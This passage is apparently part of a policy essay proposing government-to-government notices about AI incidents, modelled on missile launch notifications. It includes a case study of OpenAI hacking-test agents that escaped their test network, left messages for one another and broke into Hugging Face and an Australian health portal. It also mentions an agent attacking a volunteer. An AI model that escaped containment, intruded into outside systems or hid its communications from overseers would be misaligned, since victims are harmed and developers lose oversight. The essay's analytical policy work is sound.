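The wider discussion of responsible behaviour in space moved to UN groups. In December 2020 the General Assembly adopted a British-led resolution that asked governments which actions in space they considered threatening. A year later it set up a working group, open to every UN member, to recommend norms. The group met four times in 2022 and 2023 and ended without agreeing on a report. A smaller expert group studying a possible treaty against an arms race in space failed in 2019, which BRICS ministers called disappointing in a statement published by South Africa's foreign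 ministry. Its successor, a group of about 25 experts, agreed on a report in August 2024.

By then the Assembly had approved two rival working groups, one proposed by Britain on norms and the other by Russia on binding measures. In late 2024 governments merged them into a single group on preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects", with a mandate from 2025 to 2028. The group works by consensus and has to consider both voluntary norms and a treaty. Its final report is due in 2028.

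The BRICS position has moved slightly. The group's 2024 summit declaration accepted that "practical, non-legally binding" commitments, as well as a treaty, could help prevent an arms race in space, according to the Russian news report *Страны БРИКС выступили против гонки вооружений в космосе* (2024). In May 2026 the group's foreign ministers again called for preventing such a race, according to TASS's *BRICS countries call for prevention of arms race in space*.

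### Procedure or content?

The later efforts help separate the two explanations, at least roughly, because some had the UN mandate that the EU lacked and some avoided the military questions that divided governments in New York.

| Effort | Forum | Military conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft code, 2007–2015 | Outside the UN | Covered | Never negotiated |
| Sustainability guidelines, 2010–2019 | UN space committee | Largely avoided | 21 guidelines adopted by consensus |
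| Working group on norms, 2022–2023 | UN, open to all members | Covered | No agreed report |
| Test pledge, since 2022 | National declarations | One kind of test | More than 30 states, without Russia, China or India |
| Expert group on an arms race, 2023–2024 | UN, about 25 experts | Covered | Agreed report with no binding force |

The procedural objection that the talks lacked a mandate was enough to stop them in July 2015, before anyone had to defend a position on self-defence. At least some governments were sincere in objecting. The South American states, for example, told the General Assembly that they valued the EU's initiative but that it needed a multilateral approach to be effective.

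The dispute over content explains the code's failure to recover better than the dispute over procedure. After Marchisio named a UN mandate as the way forward, any government could have proposed one, but neither the EU nor its BRICS critics did. The working group of 2022 had the open membership and UN mandate that the critics had demanded, and it still failed. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the group first met, and relations were far worse than in 2015. The guidelines also support this explanation, because governments that could not agree on military conduct did agree on collisions and contact details, although it took them nine years.

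The two causes were connected. The EU stayed outside the UN largely because it expected opponents to use the consensus rule to block the text there. If Russia and China had helped design the process, the code might have been weaker, probably without the self-defence clause and perhaps without the restraint rule that the clause qualified.

In August 2015, Krepon proposed another way forward, in which supporters of the draft would openly start applying it among themselves while talks continued at the UN. No group of governments did this with the whole code. From 2022 on, the states that renounced destructive missile tests did something similar with a single rule, which each government could adopt without waiting for the others.

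## What an AI notice would announce

A launch notice prevents a warning crew from mistaking a test for an attack. An AI notice, meaning a message from one government to another about a major AI activity, could prevent either of two mistakes. A government might hear that a rival is close to a sudden gain in AI capability, then panic or sabotage the project. Or an AI system might get out of a test and break into computers abroad, and the country it hit might blame a hostile state. The second case is much closer to the alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, and part of it happened in July 2026.

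### A rival's breakthrough

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain the fear behind the first mistake. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that alone had it could speed up all its military research at once, and might learn to find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would expose its rivals' nuclear forces. A state that hurried might also lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Because either outcome threatens rival powers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect those powers to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence, by covertly degrading a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) or even striking a data centre. As a precedent, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme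 in the early 1960s. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose Chinese officials suspect that a new American data centre is about to train such a system. A notice that the run will produce an ordinary commercial model might reassure them if they believed it. But American officials could not be sure it was true, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. If the suspicion was correct, an honest notice would confirm it and give a saboteur the date and location of the run. A missile test does not raise this problem, because a test missile threatens nobody after it lands.

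A radar crew has minutes to judge a track, but a large training run takes weeks or months, so a worried government has time to ask questions through its embassy. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders and transparency into data centres, which are standing arrangements rather than single messages.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the same standoff would last. It would be stable only if each side could see well into the other's projects, so security at those projects would have to be strong enough to stop theft by terrorists or criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. Notices would add a little visibility, but the sender would choose what to reveal, and a state close to a breakthrough would have the most to hide. Notices about training could show good faith over several years, but they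 would do little to prevent panic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets that developers share. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives these dates:

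| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags odd network scans. Staff trace them to a hacking test and let it continue. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software store, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
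| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and make the connection. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

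For the four days after 16 July, the public knew of an attack but not who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had carried out the whole intrusion, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could not tell which model the system ran on, or whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked or one that anyone can download. It reported the attack to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an agent that nobody had claimed.

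Neither company could have worked out what happened from its own records alone. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the passwords, and that its own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

OpenAI had held some of the evidence for weeks. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the managers responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages meant. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Norway's 1994 note had similarly stalled inside the Russian state.

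Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced the intrusion. So nobody could have given advance notice of the attack, just as India could not have announced its stray BrahMos missile in advance in 2022. OpenAI could have announced the test, but it believed the test was cut off from the internet, and a notice saying so would have given Hugging Face no reason to expect an intrusion. A list of companies running hacking tests that week would have been more useful, because investigators could have asked each company to check its records.

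The case is evidence for only half of the feared mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed Hugging Face in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco, so it is not clear that the attack crossed a border, and no published account reports that a government blamed a foreign state for it. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, issued advice that described the attack as testing by OpenAI, but OpenAI had said so three days earlier.

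Officials might have reacted differently to an unexplained intrusion into a government's own network. That June, Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a speech by the head of Australia's domestic security service, who said foreign state hackers had entered an infrastructure provider's network and were mapping it to prepare for sabotage. Nothing connects those hackers with OpenAI. But an agent that got into a similar network to look for test answers would also have explored it and collected passwords, and officials who had just heard that speech could readily have blamed foreign state hackers. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

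The Norwegian rocket was harmless but looked like an attack. OpenAI's agents did break in and take data, so the victims were right that someone had attacked them. An outsider could still have been wrong about who was responsible and whether the attack was intended, and a notice could have corrected those mistakes.

### Possible triggers

A notice rule has to specify which event obliges a government to send a message. The July attack is a useful test of five possible triggers.

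| Trigger | Does it have a clear date? | Would it have helped in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above a compute threshold | Partly; the final run has one, the experiments before it do not | No; it would have announced a large model, not a hacking test |
| Test with live internet access | Yes | No; OpenAI meant the test to run offline |
| Internal use of a new model | Hardly; staff take it up in stages | Only by revealing that the model existed |
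| Public release | Yes | No; OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking |
| Incident | Yes, the day someone discovers it | Yes, from 20 July |

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is attractive because it is a number that a company can estimate before a run begins. But it can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while performing better on many useful tasks such as coding.

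Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, than for post-training, which shapes how it behaves and reasons. New post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a company could match its performance by spending $20 million and $2 million, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. A threshold between those totals would require notice of the older model but not of a newer one that performs as well.

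A lower threshold would cover both, along with many unremarkable models. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, so the anomaly may be temporary. The harder problem is deciding which compute to count. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once its experiments are included, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. If a small model learns from text that a large one wrote, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large one's.

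Compute would also have revealed little about the models in the July attack. OpenAI describes the research model that did most of the hacking as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so a notice based on compute would not have distinguished them. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents.

Among the triggers that come before an event, a test with live internet access is the most like a launch. It starts at a known time, a known company runs it, and its traffic comes from known addresses. But a rule based on internet access would have missed the July test, because OpenAI thought that test was offline. The trigger should therefore be any hacking test with a model's safeguards switched off, whether or not the test is meant to have internet access. Companies run such tests far more often than states fire long-range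 missiles, and readers would soon lose interest if each one had a notice. One monthly notice could cover a company's whole programme, but a hostile intelligence service that learned the schedule could time its own intrusion to match and leave the developer to take the blame.

Internal use matters because companies use their strongest models before anyone else can, though it has no obvious start date. Public release is easier to date, but a government can read about it in the news, so a private notice would give it only a little more time to prepare.

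The last case is the incident, for which it is hard to set a threshold. The specialists whom VOA interviewed about a planned US–China channel suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the July attack had crossed from one country to the other, it would easily have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

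Triolo's threshold is better for preventing a misreading. A quiet intrusion that shuts nothing down looks like espionage or preparation for sabotage, and if unexplained it can worry a government as much as a visible accident. But Triolo's threshold would also produce many more notices, because AI agents often test whether they can get into systems. The rule could reasonably be limited to intrusions into government networks, infrastructure and large online services.

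*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested a wider set of triggers on ten real cases. One case that met the criteria for escalation was a group linked to the Chinese state using Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, to speed up its spying on infrastructure in several countries. Another case, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work, met only the criteria for an alert. OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT also met the criteria for escalation. That is a serious problem for health authorities, but nobody would mistake it for a foreign attack, so a notice meant to prevent misreadings should leave it out.

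### Duties companies already have

A government can announce only what it knows, and in most countries the important AI activity takes place inside companies. Triolo said that Washington and Beijing would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents. Three existing laws show how legislators have written such requirements.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
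|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the test or the company learns that it will | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model, one trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
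| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same kind of incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's financial regulator |

Article 52 is the only one of the three that can produce a notice in advance. The two-week period begins once a company's plans show that a training run will pass the compute limit, even if training has not started. The rule has all the problems of using compute as a measure, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

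California's definition of an incident comes closer to what an AI notice needs. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control over a model, but only if they lead to death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), New York adopted this definition after an earlier version of its bill had counted only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

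It is doubtful that the July attack would qualify. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the clause on deception could apply. In favor of applying it, the agents got round OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deceit. But a lawyer could dispute whether breaking out of a sandbox deceives anyone, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that most official definitions count only harm that has occurred, while broader ones include events that could have caused harm. An AI notice needs a broader definition, because a foreign government can misread an intrusion that injures nobody.

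The deadlines are long compared with those for launch notices. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, California's ordinary limit would have run until 4 August and New York's until 23 July. OpenAI made its statement on 21 July, before either deadline. But its agents had gone from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. For an intrusion abroad, California's 24-hour limit is the better model, and it matches the minimum warning in the 1988 launch agreement.

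A deadline that runs from discovery also gives more time to a company that monitors its systems poorly. OpenAI's attack ended on 13 July, but the deadline would have started running a week later. A rule could require every company running hacking tests to check its records within a day or two and answer when a government asks whether an intrusion might have come from one of its companies.

### A specimen notice

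Suppose that in April 2027 an American company tests the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Some of its agents get out of the test network and enter two servers of a port operator in Shanghai. The company discovers this on 15 April, stops the test and tells the US government, which sends Beijing a notice the next day. The 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement required similar after-the-event messages for unexplained nuclear incidents, but the fields in this notice can largely follow those in launch notices.

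| Field | 1988 agreement | Hague Code | Invented AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Nothing beyond the fact of a launch | General class of missile or rocket | Hacking test of an unreleased AI model |
| Time | Planned date | Launch window | Test began 12 April; break-in 13 April; test stopped 15 April |
| Origin | Launch area | Launch area | A named company's data centre in Texas, with the network addresses the agents used |
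| Destination | Impact area, with coordinates | Planned direction | Two servers of a port operator in Shanghai |
| Number | One launch | Single or multiple, on the online form | About 40 agents working together |
| Purpose | Nothing | Nothing | A safety test; the break-in was an accident |
| Present state | Nothing | Nothing | Agents shut down; list of stolen passwords attached |
| Next message | None | None | By 19 April |

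The network addresses serve the same purpose as the impact coordinates in the 1988 notice, because the port's engineers can compare them with their own logs. In July, a server name and a shared storage account connected the two investigations, and a notice without such details would have contained little more than an apology.

The last three fields have no counterpart in a launch notice because a missile flight is soon over. An intrusion may still be going on when the notice arrives, and the victim needs to know whether the agents have stopped and which passwords to change. The sender will also learn more after the first notice. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down copies of the model family on 29 July, more than a week after its first statement.

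Purpose is the weakest field because the receiver cannot confirm it. Beijing could verify that the traffic came from Texas, but not that the company was acting alone or that the port was a chance victim. It would have to judge those claims by how honest earlier notices had been.

The specimen mentions the passwords but leaves out the rest of how the agents got in. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of what reports on agent incidents should contain, points to the whole sequence of an agent's actions, its expanded capabilities and any use of several models together. It suggests that a report could even help others reproduce the incident, though it weighs this against privacy law and trade secrets. It leaves open how to handle an agent that crosses jurisdictions. That much detail suits a company's report to its own government, but sending it to a rival would teach the rival attack methods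 and reveal how capable the model was, much as telemetry reveals a missile's performance.

The same form could be used to announce a test in advance, with the planned dates under "time" and the systems the agents may access under "destination". A rival could then watch the traffic and learn from it. Russian specialists raise this objection on China's behalf to early notice of missile flights. Companies would have the same reason to keep quiet about the most advanced models.

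### Who has proposed this

Launch notices appear in the AI literature mainly as a historical example. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop with AI companies, officials and academics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists missile launch notifications among the precedents, along with the US–Soviet hotline and voluntary inspections. The workshop's six proposals include crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents, but not advance notice of training or tests. The summary adds that companies and universities can take part in such measures, since so much AI research happens outside government. They have no similar role in launch notices, because armed forces fire the missiles.

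*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, deals with military uses of AI. It suggests that confidence-building measures could set standards for notifications about AI-enabled systems. It cites the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a Cold War precedent.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to treating a training run as a launch. It proposes that companies first tell their own government about planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps in time obtain approval beforehand, as rocket launch operators do. This borrows from rocket licensing, which protects the public from a launch, rather than from launch notices, which keep foreign radar crews from misreading one. The rule would still give a government the facts it would need if it later agreed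 to notify other governments.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes procedures for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, shared definitions, and a joint review afterwards. Their model is the US–Chinese consultations on safety at sea. The report's summary does not mention launch notices.

Governments' plans have also focused on incidents. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Five days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication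 channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. By November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the plan as covering serious incidents with either country's models.

None of these announcements commits either side to announcing a training run or a test. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, but discussing assessment methods does not commit either side to giving notice.

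### The case against the comparison

One objection to the comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internal combustion engine, and "not a discrete technology like missiles or aircraft", as CNAS puts it. A launch happens once, at one place and time, while a model develops through months of overlapping experiments, training, further training and partial use. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission during training runs in May, weeks before the hacking test that led to the attack. A rule that required notice when a test began would have applied too late, and one that required notice of every stage would produce messages constantly.

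This objection is strong against advance notices but weak against incident notices. An incident has a date, even if someone works it out only afterwards, and the sender does not need to decide when development began.

The more serious objection is that no AI event triggers a false alarm of attack the way a missile launch can. A training run does not leave an official eight minutes to decide whether to respond. The July intrusion went unexplained for days, and it led to a police report and some news coverage. If no one has to make an urgent decision, an ordinary diplomatic message will do, and a special form with a deadline may be unnecessary.

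The answer depends on which systems the agents reach. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An intruder inside a nuclear command network, even one only looking for the answers to a test, could persuade a government that someone was trying to disable its forces, which is very close to the fear in 1995. This has not happened, and such networks are presumably much harder to enter than a website's, but the agents in July found their own way to a target that nobody had given them.

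Military AI is an even closer parallel to missile launches. CNAS warns that an autonomous drone in a contested area may follow its programming in a situation its commanders never foresaw, and do something a human officer would have avoided. The other side would then see a real aircraft making a threatening move. Notice of exercises with such systems would fit better in existing agreements between armed forces than in a new agreement about AI in general.

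A government caught spying could also use a notice as an excuse, blaming a test that escaped from a laboratory. The hackers who used Claude Code to spy for China did so on purpose, but traffic from a deliberate operation might look much the same as traffic from an escaped test. The answer to false launch notices partly applies, because a government could believably claim one such accident but not a dozen against the same ministry. It works less well against spying, because a single successful theft may be all the spies wanted.

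Finally, issuing an incident notice means admitting a fault, unlike issuing a launch notice. India was slow to acknowledge its stray BrahMos missile. An AI company would have to consider customers, regulators and lawsuits before telling its government anything. OpenAI did speak up the day after it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already published its own account and had the name of an OpenAI server in its files.

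## How AI notices could be delivered and checked

A launch notice starts in or near the government that sends it, because armed forces fire the missiles and states license the space rockets. A notice that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network starts in a private company's records, and the company may not learn for weeks what its agent did. The notice then has to pass through several offices at home before it reaches one abroad.

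### From a company to a foreign government

In the invented case of April 2027, agents from an American company's hacking test get into a port operator's servers in Shanghai. The warning could stop at any of these steps:

| Step | How the warning could stop | A similar failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the break-in | Nobody looks at the right records | OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 of a breach in Australia in June |
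| Staff understand what they have found | They treat it as a fault in the test | OpenAI traced odd network scans to a hacking test in June 2026 and let the test go on |
| Executives decide to report it | They wait for more facts, or fear lawsuits | OpenAI told Australia at least ten days after learning of the breach |
| An American office receives the report | Nobody there can judge how it will look in Beijing | None known |
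| That office passes it to whoever talks to China | The two offices have no agreed procedure | None known |
| Washington sends a notice | Officials are embarrassed, or are in a dispute with Beijing | India did not use its hotlines after the stray BrahMos of 2022 |
| A Chinese office receives it | The message lies unread | Norway's note about its 1995 rocket |
| The port's engineers receive it | Security officials keep it to themselves | French Polynesia said nobody had told it of China's 2024 missile test |

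Nobody has used this route yet, so the two middle steps have no known failures, but they may still be the weakest. Under California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January, companies report to state offices. The Treasury leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so someone would have to pass the reports to it from the states.

A company can skip most of these steps by calling the victim, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they compared evidence. That is the quickest way to get passwords changed, but it does much less to calm the victim's government, which has no particular reason to believe a foreign company that says its hacking was an accident. Officials in Beijing would also want to know whether Washington had ordered the break-in, and only Washington can deny that on its own behalf. The company should therefore tell the victim and its own government at the same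 time, so that a delay on one route doesn't hold up the other.

### The Medicare case

The breach in Australia shows the uses and limits of a deadline. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including the Australian portal.

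Nothing obliged OpenAI to tell Australia within a fixed time under the American state laws, which concern reports to American offices. But their time limits can serve as a yardstick. The table gives the last day for a notice at either end of August:

| Time allowed after discovery | Discovery on 1 August | Discovery on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August | 1 September |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
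| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

A notice on 10 September misses the two shorter limits regardless of when OpenAI found out, and it meets the 15-day limit only if that was on 26 August or later. A 24-hour rule would have required the warning 9 to 39 days earlier.

It would not have shortened the time before discovery, which was at least 32 days and may have been three months. When Australia's electronic intelligence agency published its advice on the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government portal, and OpenAI did not know it.

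The Hugging Face case suggests a rule that companies search their records after hacking tests and answer when a government asks. Such a rule could have shortened that delay. The company would compare the network addresses its agents contacted with those it had meant them to contact, and look up any unexpected ones. Many government networks have publicly registered addresses, so a connection to one in Canberra would stand out. The search works only if the company keeps complete records, and a simple version would miss connections that agents route through a third party's machine.

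Under such a rule, when Australia heard about Hugging Face in July, it could have asked Washington to have OpenAI check its records for Australian addresses. A prompt answer, even "we have checked and found nothing", would be useful because satellites cannot identify whose agent is in a government's network.

A day is too short to prepare a full account, so the 24-hour notice should contain only what the victim can use immediately, such as the times, the addresses and the stolen passwords. The rest can follow within a week or two.

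### Paired offices or a shared contact point

The regular practice that staff get would be the most useful feature of paired offices like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for handling AI notices. An official who has never seen an AI incident report will not know what to do if one arrives in the middle of the night.

But a paired channel reaches only one other country. An escaped agent can go wherever it gains access, so its victim could be in almost any country. Connecting every pair among ten countries would take 45 channels, and doing the same for all 145 members of the Hague Code would take 10,440. With a shared contact point, each member would need only one connection.

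The Hague Code's online platform is the working example of a shared contact point, but it shows each notice to all 144 governments, which doesn't suit this kind of message. Japan loses nothing by telling them all that it will launch a satellite, but if the United States posted the stolen passwords and the way its agents got into the port, any of those governments could use the details to try to repeat the break-in. The EU's draft space code is a closer model for AI, since its central office would have forwarded notices to the states that an event might affect. A similar office for AI could send the details only to the victim's government, and tell the other members only that an incident had happened, in what sort of network, and that the sender had warned the victim.

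Many countries already have a national computer emergency team that takes reports of intrusions from abroad. These teams could carry the technical details, but a separate contact point may still be needed, because a technical team usually cannot speak for its government about intentions, and a victim's leaders would want to hear from someone who can. The simplest arrangement may be for the teams to handle addresses and passwords, and for a named office in each foreign ministry to handle the statement that the break-in was an accident. Both messages would need the same reference number, or the receiving government might not connect them.

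### What is known of the US–China channel

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They held the first round in September as part of the eighth round of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The incident channel announced on 25 September came out of the same contacts.

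Neither government has defined the incidents the channel is meant for. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to "AI-related incidents". The White House referred to "SI" incidents, short for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not explain what would count as one. American officials have spoken at different times of threats to national security and of serious incidents. The Medicare breach would count as an AI-related incident, but it is doubtful whether it would count as a threat to national security.

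The most detailed list of open questions comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state media. It said the two countries still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. The question about failure to report goes beyond the surviving launch agreements and the Hague Code, none of which sets a penalty for a missing notice.

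Who would answer the messages is also unknown. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but neither will monitor the channel himself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements had named no staff for the channel and no procedure for responding to an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had described the two sides as still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so it was evidently not yet working.

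It is also unclear whether the next round took place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had promised it "by November", and Xinhua said it would take place in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November and described the deadline more loosely as the fourth quarter. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the 27 November date. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the round as due that month. By 3 December neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place.

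The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange, but the questions about the channel would all remain open.

Placing the talks inside the trade negotiations helps because Bessent and He meet often and have the authority to make decisions. But the two countries quarrel most over trade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The 1988 launch agreement survived worse quarrels, but its negotiators had separated it from the larger arms treaty.

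A military route also exists through the two defence ministries' working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That group would be better suited than a finance ministry to receive news that an agent had got into a military network. But the military route has problems too, since a separate memorandum on preventing accidents between the two forces has moved slowly amid disagreements within the American administration.

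The United States and China need some channel for AI notices. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The military working group and the embassies could carry such an assurance today, but it has no agreed form or deadline, and nobody has the job of sending it.

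### What outsiders can check

Launch notices work partly because the receiver can check them with its own satellites and radars. For AI, the closest equivalent is watching data centres. Satellite images show a site's buildings, rooftop cooling equipment and substations, from which an analyst can estimate how much power the site can use. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking listed Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre by power capacity, at about 946 megawatts, and nobody can hide a site of that size for long.

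Its power use reveals how much computing it could do, and hardly anything about what the computing is for. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. These are rough values for a chip of a few years ago. The site could then hold about 680,000 chips, which together would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second:

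10²⁶ ÷ (2.7 × 10²⁰) ≈ 370,000 seconds, or a little over four days.

In four days at full power, the company could train a model up to the limit in California's law, answer customers' questions, or run thousands of small experiments. Customer demand varies with the time of day, so a perfectly steady power load may hint at training, but a company can fill its quiet hours with other work. Outside observers would therefore find it hard to tell whether a notice that the site was only serving customers was true.

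Watching data centres is no help at all with incidents. A hacking test may occupy a small corner of one building, and its traffic leaves through the same cables as everything else. Here the victim's own records are the best check, and how far they go depends on the claim:

| Claim in the notice about the Shanghai port | Who could check it | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered two servers on 13 April | The port's engineers, from their logs | Whether agents entered other machines that kept no logs |
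| The traffic came from a data centre in Texas | The port's engineers and network operators | Who was using the data centre |
| About 40 agents took part | The port's engineers, in part | The true number, since several agents can share an address |
| The company was testing an unreleased model | Nobody outside the company | What the model is and what it can do |
| The break-in was an accident | Nobody outside the company | Whether someone chose the port |
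| The company has shut the agents down | The port, for its own network | Whether copies are running elsewhere |
| The company has deleted the data it took | Nobody outside the company | Whether anyone kept a copy |

The receiver can thus confirm most of what happened to the port but almost nothing about the sender, and the claims about the sender are the reassuring ones. A correct date and address offer little reassurance, because a spy agency caught in the port's network would readily confirm them too.

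The company could narrow the gap a little by including in its first notice a hash, a short string of characters computed from its complete records of the test. Anyone who later saw the records could recompute the hash, and it would differ if even one character had been altered, so the company could not secretly rewrite them. It could keep the records private unless a dispute arose, and then perhaps show them only to an expert both governments trust. A hash cannot show that the records were complete or honest when the company computed it, but a company with only a day to invent false records is likely to make mistakes.

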